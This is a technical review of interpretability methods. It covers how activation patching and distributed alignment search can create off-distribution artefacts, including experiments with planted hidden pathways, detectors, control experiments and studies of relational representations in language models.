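Suppose an intervention gives a margin of 2, clamping changes it to −1, and the median natural margin is 3. Then HPC is (2 + 1)/3 = 1. In network B, clamping would hold the mismatch unit at zero and undo the flipped answer, so HPC would detect the artefact. A change in the null space doesn't affect later neurons, so its HPC is zero.

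HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model and task. A stricter version, which clamps only neurons that are almost never active, scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed pathways, because these work through neurons the model also uses naturally. A score based only on how unusual the later activations were ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 across the three types. The clamping step matters because an unusual activation may not affect the decision.

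These results are weaker evidence about real models than the scores suggest. All three types push single units outside their natural range, which is what HPC tests for. Clamping a silent pathway is also close to switching it off, which is the operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore call these types a sanity check.

The results also vary between runs and with how the scores are aggregated. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the HPC score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The scores above are averages over configurations. If all GPT-2 interventions on the gender task are pooled instead, HPC scores only 0.68 to 0.77 on the three types. The local-PCA distance remains below chance in both cases.

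### Ordinary values in an unnatural combination

The in-range pathways are the best test of the problem with broken correlations, because every neuron they drive stays within its natural range and only the combination of values is unnatural.

Suppose two later neurons each take values between 0 and 1 in natural runs, but are always equal. An intervention that sets them to 0.9 and 0.1 keeps each within its natural range, so checking neurons one at a time would not flag it, and clamping each to its range changes nothing. The intervention can still change the answer if the next computation depends on the difference between the two neurons. Detecting the problem requires knowing that they are normally equal.

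Liu and Chen therefore tried a version of HPC that first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations for the same answer. In the example, this would change (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) and remove the difference. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors for in-range pathways.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance at the site | HPC with clamping only | HPC with local surface |
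|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The local surface helps in the three larger models, but on the gender task it is close to useless in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these results rest on little data, since GPT-2 produced only 71 in-range wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task, and in Qwen2.5-7B only six of 24 configurations had enough to score. Even so, no detector in the study is reliable on in-range pathways, and Liu and Chen describe these pathways as an open problem.

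Naturally occurring pathways could be even harder to detect. Even an in-range pathway switches on only when u·x exceeds its natural maximum, so the input to the planted unit does go out of range along u. Anyone who knew u could detect this immediately. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which direction to check, and with hundreds of dimensions, even a new natural state will probably exceed the recorded maximum along some directions.

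### How often DAS uses a planted pathway

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, DAS often used those pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed types.

| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
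| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

The model's own signal is strong on the agreement task, and DAS in GPT-2 mostly used that signal instead of the planted pathways. These shares depend on how easy the pathways are to use. Liu and Chen chose the strength of the planted units rather than measuring it in real models, so the table shows that DAS can use a shortcut when one exists, but doesn't show how often it goes wrong in practice.

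Even a direction trained on the original model can use a planted pathway if the researcher makes the patch stronger than normal. With patches at up to four times the normal strength, 31% to 77% of such a direction's successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated when visible pathways were present.

Restricted DAS gave the clearest false positives. In GPT-2, it still changed 12% to 26% of the answers on the gender task when visible pathways were present, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated.

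To try to prevent the problem in GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty to DAS that grows as later MLP activations move away from natural activations for the desired answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could evidently have used the model's own mechanism even without the penalty.

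Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, but at least 92% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. These runs also don't show whether the penalty works against in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS had not relied on those pathways even without the penalty.

### Interventions in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways, adding the name task as a third task. They counted successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural range supplies more than a typical margin. For whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

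To see what this count could miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence that these interventions rarely depend on single units going out of range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of activations.

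Liu and Chen ran restricted DAS on Pythia-6.9B, excluding the direction that DAS had found and the single direction along which natural states vary most. Restricted DAS still changed 24% to 33% of the answers on average, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that models spread real information over many directions, so success after excluding a few of them does not prove an illusion.

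Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 when one high-variance direction was excluded, and 47 of 155 did when four were excluded, about 30% in both cases. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last position in layer 20. The strict version of HPC flagged none of them, so the interventions were driving neurons that the model normally uses, but beyond their usual range.

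Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off as a check. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself and distort the score. In addition, HPC measures the lost margin, not whether the answer changes. If clamping reduces a margin from 9 to 5 and the typical margin is 3, HPC is 1.33, but the answer stays the same. The flagged interventions had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same site, so some of them may simply have activated the natural mechanism too strongly.

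HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last position. Tanyel and Ayvaz found another possible route in six unmodified models. They compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of these, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another region. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Holding all later attention patterns as they were in the base run removed 75% of the summed effect. HPC would detect such an effect only if the intervention also pushed an MLP neuron at the last position out of its range.

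### Do planted pathways resemble natural ones?

There is some reason to think that trained models contain pathways like the planted ones. Makelov and colleagues gave reasons to expect usable dormant directions in many MLP layers, and half of the planted units read such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results also suggest that unmodified models contain routes that learned patches can use but whole-state patches do not.

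The planted units respond in a more artificial way. They do nothing up to a threshold just outside the benchmark data, and then strongly affect the two answers that the task compares. The dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' argument has no such threshold. It works through the layer's existing output weights, so even a small movement along it has some effect. The direction they found in GPT-2 also rarely changed the answer. DAS would be less likely to use natural pathways that are weaker or less well aligned with the task.

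"Hidden" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Liu and Chen checked that the pathways were inactive on their template sentences, not on text in general, and they took the natural ranges from the same sentences. Patching may push a neuron outside its range for sentences about kings and queens, but to a value it also takes on a news article. The patched model would then be using a pathway that it also uses on ordinary text. Liu and Chen acknowledge that a separate set of natural prompts would give a stricter reference.

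The labels also show only whether an intervention relied on the planted pathways. An intervention that still succeeds without them could have used one of the model's own hidden pathways, and a detector that correctly flagged this would be scored as wrong. The results on unmodified models suggest that such cases are rare for pathways visible in single units, but nobody knows how common they are for in-range pathways.

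Of the four types, in-range pathways are probably the most like what training would produce by accident. Trained models usually spread information over many neurons, and a mismatch between two activations can affect many later neurons slightly without pushing any of them to an extreme. If so, current detectors are worst at finding the artefacts that matter most for claims about relations.

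## Controls for off-distribution artefacts

Because detectors can miss unnatural combinations of ordinary values, researchers also use control experiments. A control usually rules out one alternative explanation for a patch's effect but leaves others possible.

### The size of the change

A matched control tests whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect as the original patch. It uses a second patch that moves the network's state equally far but should have no effect if the hypothesis is right.

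Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used such a control in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) to find where Google's Gemma 3 27B stores its confidence in an answer. The prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer and a request to rate that answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which reduced the rating to the lowest class. They then restored the clean activation at a single position. At layer 25, restoring the line break after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). The clean and corrupted activations had a cosine similarity of 0.999 at both positions.

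This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the recovery, although the match is only approximate. The average ratio of the two activations' lengths was 0.94 at the line break and 0.98 at the next token. Combined with the cosine similarities, these ratios imply a step of about 7% of the activation's length at the line break and 5% at the next token.

Kumaran and colleagues also take these figures as evidence that their interventions stayed within the natural distribution, but the figures support this claim much less strongly. At the line break, the activations for two different questions nearly always have a cosine similarity of 0.998 or more. The differences between questions therefore span a very small angle, and a change of that size in the wrong direction could take the activations outside the natural distribution. When the researchers steered the model by adding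 a confidence direction to its activations, the similarity dropped to between 0.992 and 0.995 at the stronger of their two main settings. This is below the natural range in their table, although their text describes it as well within that range.

More importantly for relations between activations, the checks cover one position at a time. The restored activation is natural on its own because it comes from a clean run, but the combination of a clean line break and corrupted answer tokens may be unnatural. Measuring similarity or length at one position cannot detect this.

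A matched control can succeed even when the effect is an artefact. Suppose network B, which has a hidden unit that flips its answer when a and b differ, also has an activation c that doesn't affect the output. Shuffling c moves the state as far as shuffling b, but accuracy stays at 100%. The control correctly shows that the size of the change doesn't explain b's effect, but that effect still comes entirely from the hidden unit.

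Researchers can also compare an ablation with a control that removes a similar amount of variation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. He ablated the direction a probe had found, then ablated random directions along which the activations varied by a similar amount (within 20%). In all 32 settings, ablating the random directions removed at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. When ablating the probe's direction did damage, the amount of variation removed was therefore not the reason.

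### Placebo patches

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, build a matched control into their score. They want to know whether a model's answer depends on the written reasoning that precedes it. They replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without the reasoning, and measure the drop in the log-probability of the answer. They then patch the same number of randomly chosen other positions and compare the two drops:

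score = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

The score is set to zero if it would be negative or if both drops are tiny. If the reasoning drop is 0.5 and the control drop is 0.1, the score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

However, the other positions include the question, which the model also needs. If patching them lowers the log-probability by 0.4, the score falls to 0.11, even though the reasoning tokens matter just as much. A good control position has to be unimportant for the task, and choosing positions at random does not ensure this.

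The same work describes a placebo check that replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens with random noise or randomised states. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues expect a low score if their measure is specific to the reasoning, but they report no results. Their expectation is questionable because noise removes the reasoning as thoroughly as activations from a run without it, so a model that relies on the reasoning should do badly in both cases. A high placebo score could mean that the model needs the reasoning or that noise disrupts the model.

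A more informative placebo keeps the information under test and changes everything else. To test whether an activation carries confidence, for example, a researcher can replace it with the activation from another question that the model answered with the same confidence. If the hypothesis is right, the model's confidence rating should stay the same, unless foreign activations disrupt the model in general.

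### General damage

An intervention may also change the output just by damaging the model. Damage makes the answer worse, but there is no reason to expect it to produce one particular new answer. A directed-change test therefore checks whether the output moves to the value the hypothesis predicts.

Kumaran and colleagues combined such a test with the placebo just described. They took 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence questions and replaced each question's activation at the line break, once with the activation from another question in the same confidence group and once with one from the opposite group. They matched the replacements on question and answer length. Replacements from the opposite group moved the rating towards that group more than same-group replacements did, and the effect was largest at layer 26.

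An upward shift in confidence is more informative than a downward one. Corrupting the answer tokens had pushed the rating down to the lowest class, so damage alone could explain a fall but not easily a rise. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, the upward shift was larger, although the researchers suggest that this is because the model rated most of its answers near the top of the scale.

The number of possible outputs also affects whether damage can be distinguished from a directed change. With only two, every error is also the answer the intervention was predicted to produce, so the two can't be told apart by the output. With ten classes, errors spread evenly over the other nine would match the prediction only one time in nine.

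Even a perfect match with the prediction does not prove that the hypothesised mechanism is correct. If a researcher wrongly believes that network B reports b, every patch of b gives the predicted answer, because the hidden unit's flips make the output equal b. In the planted-pathway experiments, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism also gave exactly the answers the researchers were looking for.

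The patched activation may also carry something that only correlates with the variable of interest. For example, questions that a model answers confidently may be easier or concern more familiar subjects, and matching questions on length does not rule this out. The swap therefore shows that the activation at the line break carries something that moves the rating towards the other question's, but this may not be confidence itself.

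### Training patches to stay close to natural states

Instead of checking for unnatural states afterwards, researchers can try to avoid creating them. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, a penalty added to the training of DAS. For each patch, they work out which values the hypothesis's variables should have afterwards. They then average the activations from ordinary inputs that have those values, and penalise the patched activation for differing from this average:

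L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

ĥ is the patched activation and h_CL is the average. The first term grows with the distance between them, and the second lowers the loss as their directions become more similar. The loss reaches its minimum of −½ when they are equal. DAS then minimises its usual loss plus ε times L_CL, where the researcher chooses ε.

Grant and colleagues added this penalty to a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With small values of ε, the patched activations moved closer to natural ones and the patches still changed the output as predicted.

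Another version of the penalty replaces the usual loss and applies only to the directions DAS has assigned to a variable. It was tested on artificial activations in ten classes, arranged in a grid with two values of one feature and five of another, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Compared with ordinary DAS, it reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Patches produced the predicted output 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

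Across 30 training runs, a smaller distance also correlated with higher accuracy on new classes, and the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy. But these runs used three different combinations of losses, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the losses rather than the distance itself.

The artificial data avoid the hardest problem with relations because the grid contains every combination of the two features, so natural examples exist for any patch that changes one feature. If two activations match on every ordinary input, there is no h_CL for a patch that makes them differ. Even in the language model experiment, the original data contained few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a matching input for each patch. They also warn that reducing the distance does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways.

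### Moving a patched state back

Another approach is to edit the activation first and then move it back towards the natural states. Luo and colleagues do this with their diffusion model, which they trained to turn noisy activations into realistic ones. They mix the edited activation with random noise, half and half in their main experiments, and use the model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows larger corrections to the activation but also erases more of the edit.

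Correcting activations with a diffusion model makes steered text more fluent, but it also introduces some error. When Luo and colleagues applied the correction to unedited activations in Llama 8B, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05. A sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20, so the diffusion model is more accurate, but a researcher should still measure how the correction changes unpatched runs. More fluent text also doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

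Moving a patched state back to the natural states can undo the change under test when the claim is about a relation. If a and b are always equal on natural inputs, this correction removes any mismatch that the patch created between them. If the patch's effect then disappears, the original effect may have been an artefact, or the network may really compare a and b, and the correction removed the mismatch that caused the effect.

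An effect that survives the correction is more useful, provided the researcher checks that the mismatch also survived. But the mismatch may have survived because the correction didn't account for the relation between the activations. The diffusion model processes each token separately, so it can't detect a mismatch between activations at two positions. Luo and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest modelling several tokens jointly.

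Correcting only part of an activation can still leave the whole activation off-distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers models along a curved surface fitted to natural activations in the 64 directions of greatest variation, and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation unchanged. The steered part stays close to natural values, but its combination with the unchanged part may not occur naturally. The straight-line method used for comparison replaces the whole activation, so a difference in results could come from the shape of the path or from how much of the activation is replaced.

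Interventions usually can't stay exactly within the set of activations that real prompts could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely produces an activation outside this set. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are separate points. Researchers can therefore only require a patched activation to be close to natural ones, and they have to choose how close.

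### Automatic warnings and their cut-offs

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation from ordinary ones and automatically flags those that lie too far away.

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations. Suppose a and b each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The states (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The measure can therefore detect a broken correlation, but only if the researcher fits it to a and b jointly. Fitted to b alone, it gives 2 and −2 the same distance. It also misses dependence without correlation, as in the disc example, where patching can produce states outside the edge.

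The library checks the patched activation itself. An activation copied unchanged from another ordinary run should normally pass, even if it does not fit the rest of the network's state. The check is more useful for zero ablation, which inserts a value that may never occur in an ordinary run.

Mahalanobis distance has no natural cut-off for deciding that an activation is off-distribution. For normally distributed activations, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so the typical distance in the 4,096 dimensions of Nadaf's models is about 64. The correlations are also difficult to estimate, because Nadaf's experiments use about 695 pairs of answers per model, which give at most 1,390 activations at a given place in the network. With fewer activations than dimensions, the distance is undefined until the researcher adds an adjustment, and the result depends on that adjustment.

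A researcher could set the cut-off to flag, say, 1% of held-out ordinary activations. This fixes the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs but does not show how many artefacts the check will miss.

The library then labels a flagged distant patch "harmless" if its effect is small and "pernicious" if its effect is large. A patch can therefore get the "pernicious" label simply because it changes an important component, or because it breaks a relation the network really uses. A dormant change that matters only in another context would count as harmless. Nadaf describes the method as only a partial mitigation.

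The test by Grant and colleagues adds the unnatural part of a patched state to natural states and measures how much the output changes. It uses a cut-off on that change instead of a cut-off on distance. Researchers still have to choose how many neighbouring activations define the natural states and how many dimensions those states locally occupy.

### Leftover copies of the information

If an ablation or patch has no effect, the network may not need the information, or the intervention may have left another copy of it in place. Jiang gives the example of a network that stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y). A probe reads the first number, and the researcher sets that number to zero, leaving (0, y). A new probe can then read y from the second number as accurately as before. If the rest of the network uses the second number, performance doesn't change, even though the network still needs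 y. Performance collapses if the network uses the first number, even though y is still available in the second.

Jiang recommends training a new probe after every ablation. He did this for networks that tracked properties such as whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. In one network, the original probe was 98.7% accurate and a new probe trained after the ablation was 98.8% accurate, so the information was still present even though the ablation had removed one way of reading it.

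To remove more of the information, he trained a linear probe, deleted its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the odd-or-even task and a task about permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when he deleted single directions. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. A researcher who deleted only single directions would have concluded that these networks hardly used the information.

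This method has its own problems. On a task about nested brackets, the procedure always reached the limit of 100 dimensions, and deleting 100 random dimensions was enough to lower performance by between 31% and 64%. In larger pretrained models, it reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Linear probes can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. In one run, a new probe scored 51.4%, practically chance, but the network still solved the task well.

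A large drop after removing dozens of directions may also occur because the resulting state is unnatural. Removing random sets of directions only partly controls for this, because the sets match the number of dimensions removed but not the amount of variation. In most of Jiang's settings, the first probe direction alone carried tens of times as much variation as a random one. Retraining the probe is therefore most useful for interpreting an intervention that has no effect.

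The same check works for patches. After replacing b, a researcher can train a new probe to see whether the old value of b is still readable, including at other positions and in later layers. If it is, the network may be comparing a with the old copy of b.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a language model correctly completes sentences such as "Ann is on floor 3 and Ben is on floor 7, so the number of floors separating them is". A researcher believes that the model stores Ann's floor in an activation a and Ben's in an activation b, and that later layers compute the distance between the two floors. Both activations come from the same layer, at the positions of the two floor numbers. The floors run from 0 to 9, so the distance has ten possible values.

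The researcher should first write down what each rival explanation predicts. One easily overlooked explanation is that the model, which reads from left to right, may already have worked out the distance and stored it in b by the time it processes Ben's floor. Patching b would then transfer a finished answer, and later layers would not need to compare the floors. To separate these possibilities, the replacement for b should come from a sentence with a different floor for Ann. The table gives the predicted answers when the original floors are 3 and 7, for which the model normally answers 4.

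| Replacement | Later layers compare a and b | b already contains the distance |
|---|---|---|
| b from a sentence with floors 0 and 7 | 4 | 7 |
| b from a sentence with floors 0 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| a from a sentence with floors 4 and 9 | 3 | 4 |
| a from floors 4 and 9, b from floors 0 and 8 | 4 | 8 |

If mixed states merely damage the model, its answers should be wrong without following either column.

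The first row is a placebo, because b comes from a different sentence but Ben's floor stays the same. The last row is a stricter matched control. Replacing both activations usually moves the state further than replacing one, but the answer should stay at 4 because both people move up one floor. A model that responds only to the size of the change should do worse in this row than in the others. The researcher should still measure the distances and compare patches of similar size, and should begin with whole-state patches because they don't involve a trained direction, which could exploit artefacts.

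The next step is to test whether a and b interact. Moving Ben from floor 7 to floor 8 should raise the answer from 4 to 5 if Ann is on floor 3, but lower it from 2 to 1 if she is on floor 9. If b had a fixed effect, the direction of the change would not depend on a.

These results would show that later layers can use the patched activations to compute the distance between the floors. To find out whether they do so in ordinary runs, the researcher needs ordinary sentences with the same pairs of floors. The patched run with floors 3 and 5, for example, should resemble an ordinary run with floors 3 and 5 in its later activations as well as its answer. The researcher can use Hidden-Pathway Contribution to check whether the answer depends on later neurons going beyond their usual range. Any measure of how far the patched activations are from ordinary ones should cover a and b jointly, and the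 researcher should choose its cut-off before seeing the results.

The researcher should then remove the information about Ben's floor from b, confirm with a new probe that it is gone, and test whether the model gets ordinary sentences wrong. As a control, the researcher should repeat the test after instead removing an irrelevant part of b that varies as much. If accuracy stays high without the floor information, the researcher should look for copies of it elsewhere before concluding that the model does not use b.

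The protocol depends on sentences in which the distance varies. If Ben were always four floors above Ann, every patch that changed the distance would create a combination that none of the unpatched sentences produce. The researcher could collect new sentences with other distances, but the model might handle those differently from the original ones.

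## Studies that report reliance on relations between activations

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examines how models answer "What is the capital of Poland?" after an example about France and Paris. At a certain depth, the model would output "Poland" if it stopped there. An MLP layer then adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the answer to "Warsaw".

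The researchers took this vector from the Poland run and substituted it for MLP outputs in runs where GPT-2 Medium was about to output the name of another country. If the vector maps a country to its capital, "China" should become "Beijing" and "Somalia" should become "Mogadishu". Williams points out that the intervention did not always succeed. Often the right capital moved well up the model's ranking of possible next tokens without becoming its answer. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, although it failed less often in other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

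General damage can't explain the successes, because it would not produce the correct capital for each country. It is less clear whether the altered states occur naturally. The vector comes from an ordinary run, and adding it to the "China" state may give a state close to the one from which the model normally answers "Beijing", but the success rates alone don't show that it does.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* suggests that the vectors a model adds to get from a country to its capital may be the same offsets that researchers compute by subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the vector for "Athens". However, the model may only add a stored vector to that of whatever country it is processing, without doing the subtraction itself.

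Williams therefore treats the study only as a hint of causal sensitivity to a relation. That reading assumes that the model computes the offset between France and Paris and then applies it to Poland, which the experiment did not test. The question also names the relation in words ("the capital of"), so the model can answer without inferring it from the example.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

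Suppose again that a model computes how many floors separate Ann and Ben, with activation a representing Ann's floor and activation b representing Ben's. A study could support any of three claims about this model.

- **The model uses each activation.** Replacing a changes the answer, and so does replacing b. A model that added a score from each would pass this test too.
- **The model uses a position.** The natural values of one activation lie along a curve or in a plane, and moving the activation along it changes the output in the matching order. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this for days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday.
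- **The model compares two activations.** The effect of moving b depends on a, in the way the relation predicts.

Claims about position and claims about comparison are particularly easy to confuse, because both mention distances between activations. The Wednesday and Thursday vectors usually come from separate runs. When the model processes a sentence that mentions only Wednesday, no layer receives a Thursday vector to compare it with. The arrangement of the days can still matter, because the output of later layers depends on where the current vector lies. Merullo and colleagues' result is also about position, since the model moves one activation to a new position and decodes the answer from that position.

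### Character counts and line widths

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Zeroing the activation's component in this kind of subspace greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had a much smaller effect. That control is weak, because a random subspace probably contains far less variation than one chosen to capture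 the counts. The fact that the loss rose mainly before line breaks is better evidence that the subspace represents the count.

For a more precise test, they used a line that had reached 42 characters, with a limit of 50. The next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. They then replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count c:

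new state = old state − average for 42 + average for c

Doing this within the six dimensions alone changed whether the model broke the line, which supports the claim that the model uses a position along a curve.

The patched states are only partly natural. A count of 20 with a line width of 50 is an ordinary combination. Gurnee and colleagues also set the previous token's count six characters lower so that the two counts would be consistent. However, the comma before that token kept its original count of 30. With c set to 20, the last three tokens would have counts of 30, 14 and 20, which no real line could produce.

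An attention head multiplies a query by a key, so the effect of one on the attention score depends on the other. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence in the weights that certain "boundary heads" use this to compare the character count with the line width. They trained probes for both quantities, then passed the probe directions through the heads' query and key weights. In the residual stream, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After passing through a boundary head's weights, they had a similarity close to 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

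On ordinary text, each boundary head responded most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together could. These observations involved no patching, so off-distribution artefacts cannot explain them. They are good evidence that the heads compare the number of characters in the current line with the line width.

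Gurnee and colleagues also disturbed the count by editing the text. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, made some counting heads attend to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The model computed every activation itself, but this test concerns how it counts rather than how it compares the count with the line width.

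### Entities and relations on a grid

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) use "relation" for something described in the text, such as living in a city. In their stories, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers number people and relations by order of appearance, so Berlin belongs to person 2 and relation 2.

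They used a regression to find directions in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B Instruct that predict these two numbers from the activation at each city's name. The cities form a grid when plotted along the top two directions. The method does not use the model's answers, so unlike DAS it cannot select a direction just because patching it has a large effect.

The researchers then moved the activations of cities in 50 stories towards 10,000 points across this plane. A city's logit was highest when its activation lay in its own cell of the grid and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Pushing activations further along the two directions reduced accuracy substantially, while pushing them along random directions with the same coefficients had little or no effect.

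They also applied steering to the question. Given "Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", the model should answer "Austin". Shifting Phoenix's relation number from 1 to 2 should change the answer to "Berlin", because it marks Phoenix as a place of residence. Such steering lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the expected new answer in all five sets of stories.

These results support the claim that the model uses positions in a plane. Many of the patched states are probably unnatural, because natural activations cluster in the cells, while the 10,000 points also cover the gaps. Moving Berlin into Perm's cell also puts two cities in a cell that normally holds one.

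Dai and colleagues propose that the model computes a cell from the question and retrieves the city from the matching cell. This would involve comparing two activations, but moving only the city or only the question doesn't establish that the model does so. A stronger test would move both Berlin and the question to the same new cell. The model should then answer "Berlin" again, provided no other city was there.

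### Joint dependence among months

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, devised a task in which the prompt never states the relation between the months. One prompt says that a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same time as between May 13 and a month the model has to supply. If the months given are A, B and C, the answer is C + (B − A), which here is July. March alone doesn't determine the difference, because it is two months after January but only one after February.

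Llama 3.1 8B chose the right month 62.2% of the time and ranked it in its top three 85.4% of the time. The model therefore depends on the relation between A and B on ordinary inputs. It is still unclear where and in what form it does so.

To find out, Arora and colleagues ran the model on every combination of months and split the activation at the last token into parts:

activation = mean + parts for A, B and C + parts for AB, BC and CA + part for ABC

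The AB part is what depends on A and B jointly, after subtracting the mean and the separate effects of A and B. For example, suppose A and B are each +1 or −1 and an activation equals 3 + 2A + AB. The mean is 3, the A part is 2A and the AB part is the final term, AB.

Removing the AB part lowered the model's top-three accuracy most around layers 15 to 17. After layer 17, removing the ABC part lowered accuracy sharply. The AB part was arranged by the difference B − A, and the ABC part became arranged by the answer at layer 18. Removing the BC or CA part had almost no effect, even though both were also strongly arranged by the corresponding differences before layer 17, so the model doesn't necessarily use a part that has clear geometry.

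Keeping only the mean and the AB part preserved accuracy until about layer 17. After that, keeping only the mean and the ABC part gave higher accuracy than the unmodified model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other parts may interfere with the answer in the last layers.

Both kinds of test create artificial states. In the example above, the activation is naturally 0, 2, 4 or 6, but removing the joint part leaves 1 or 5. Accuracy improved even though these values never occur naturally, which shows that an unnatural state can also help performance.

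The researchers then changed the represented difference by adding the average AB part for one difference and subtracting the average for another. This shifted the answer by the expected number of months, most effectively in layers 15 to 17. AB parts from a similar task about hours also restored most of the accuracy that the months task had lost without its own AB parts. Damage is a poor explanation for such directed changes. However, A and B always determine B − A, so changing the represented difference without changing the separate parts for A and B created a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run.

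When Arora and colleagues intervene, a single vector already contains the difference between the two months. Their results show that later layers use that vector's position. The model must have combined information about the months before this point, but the interventions do not identify which activations it compared.

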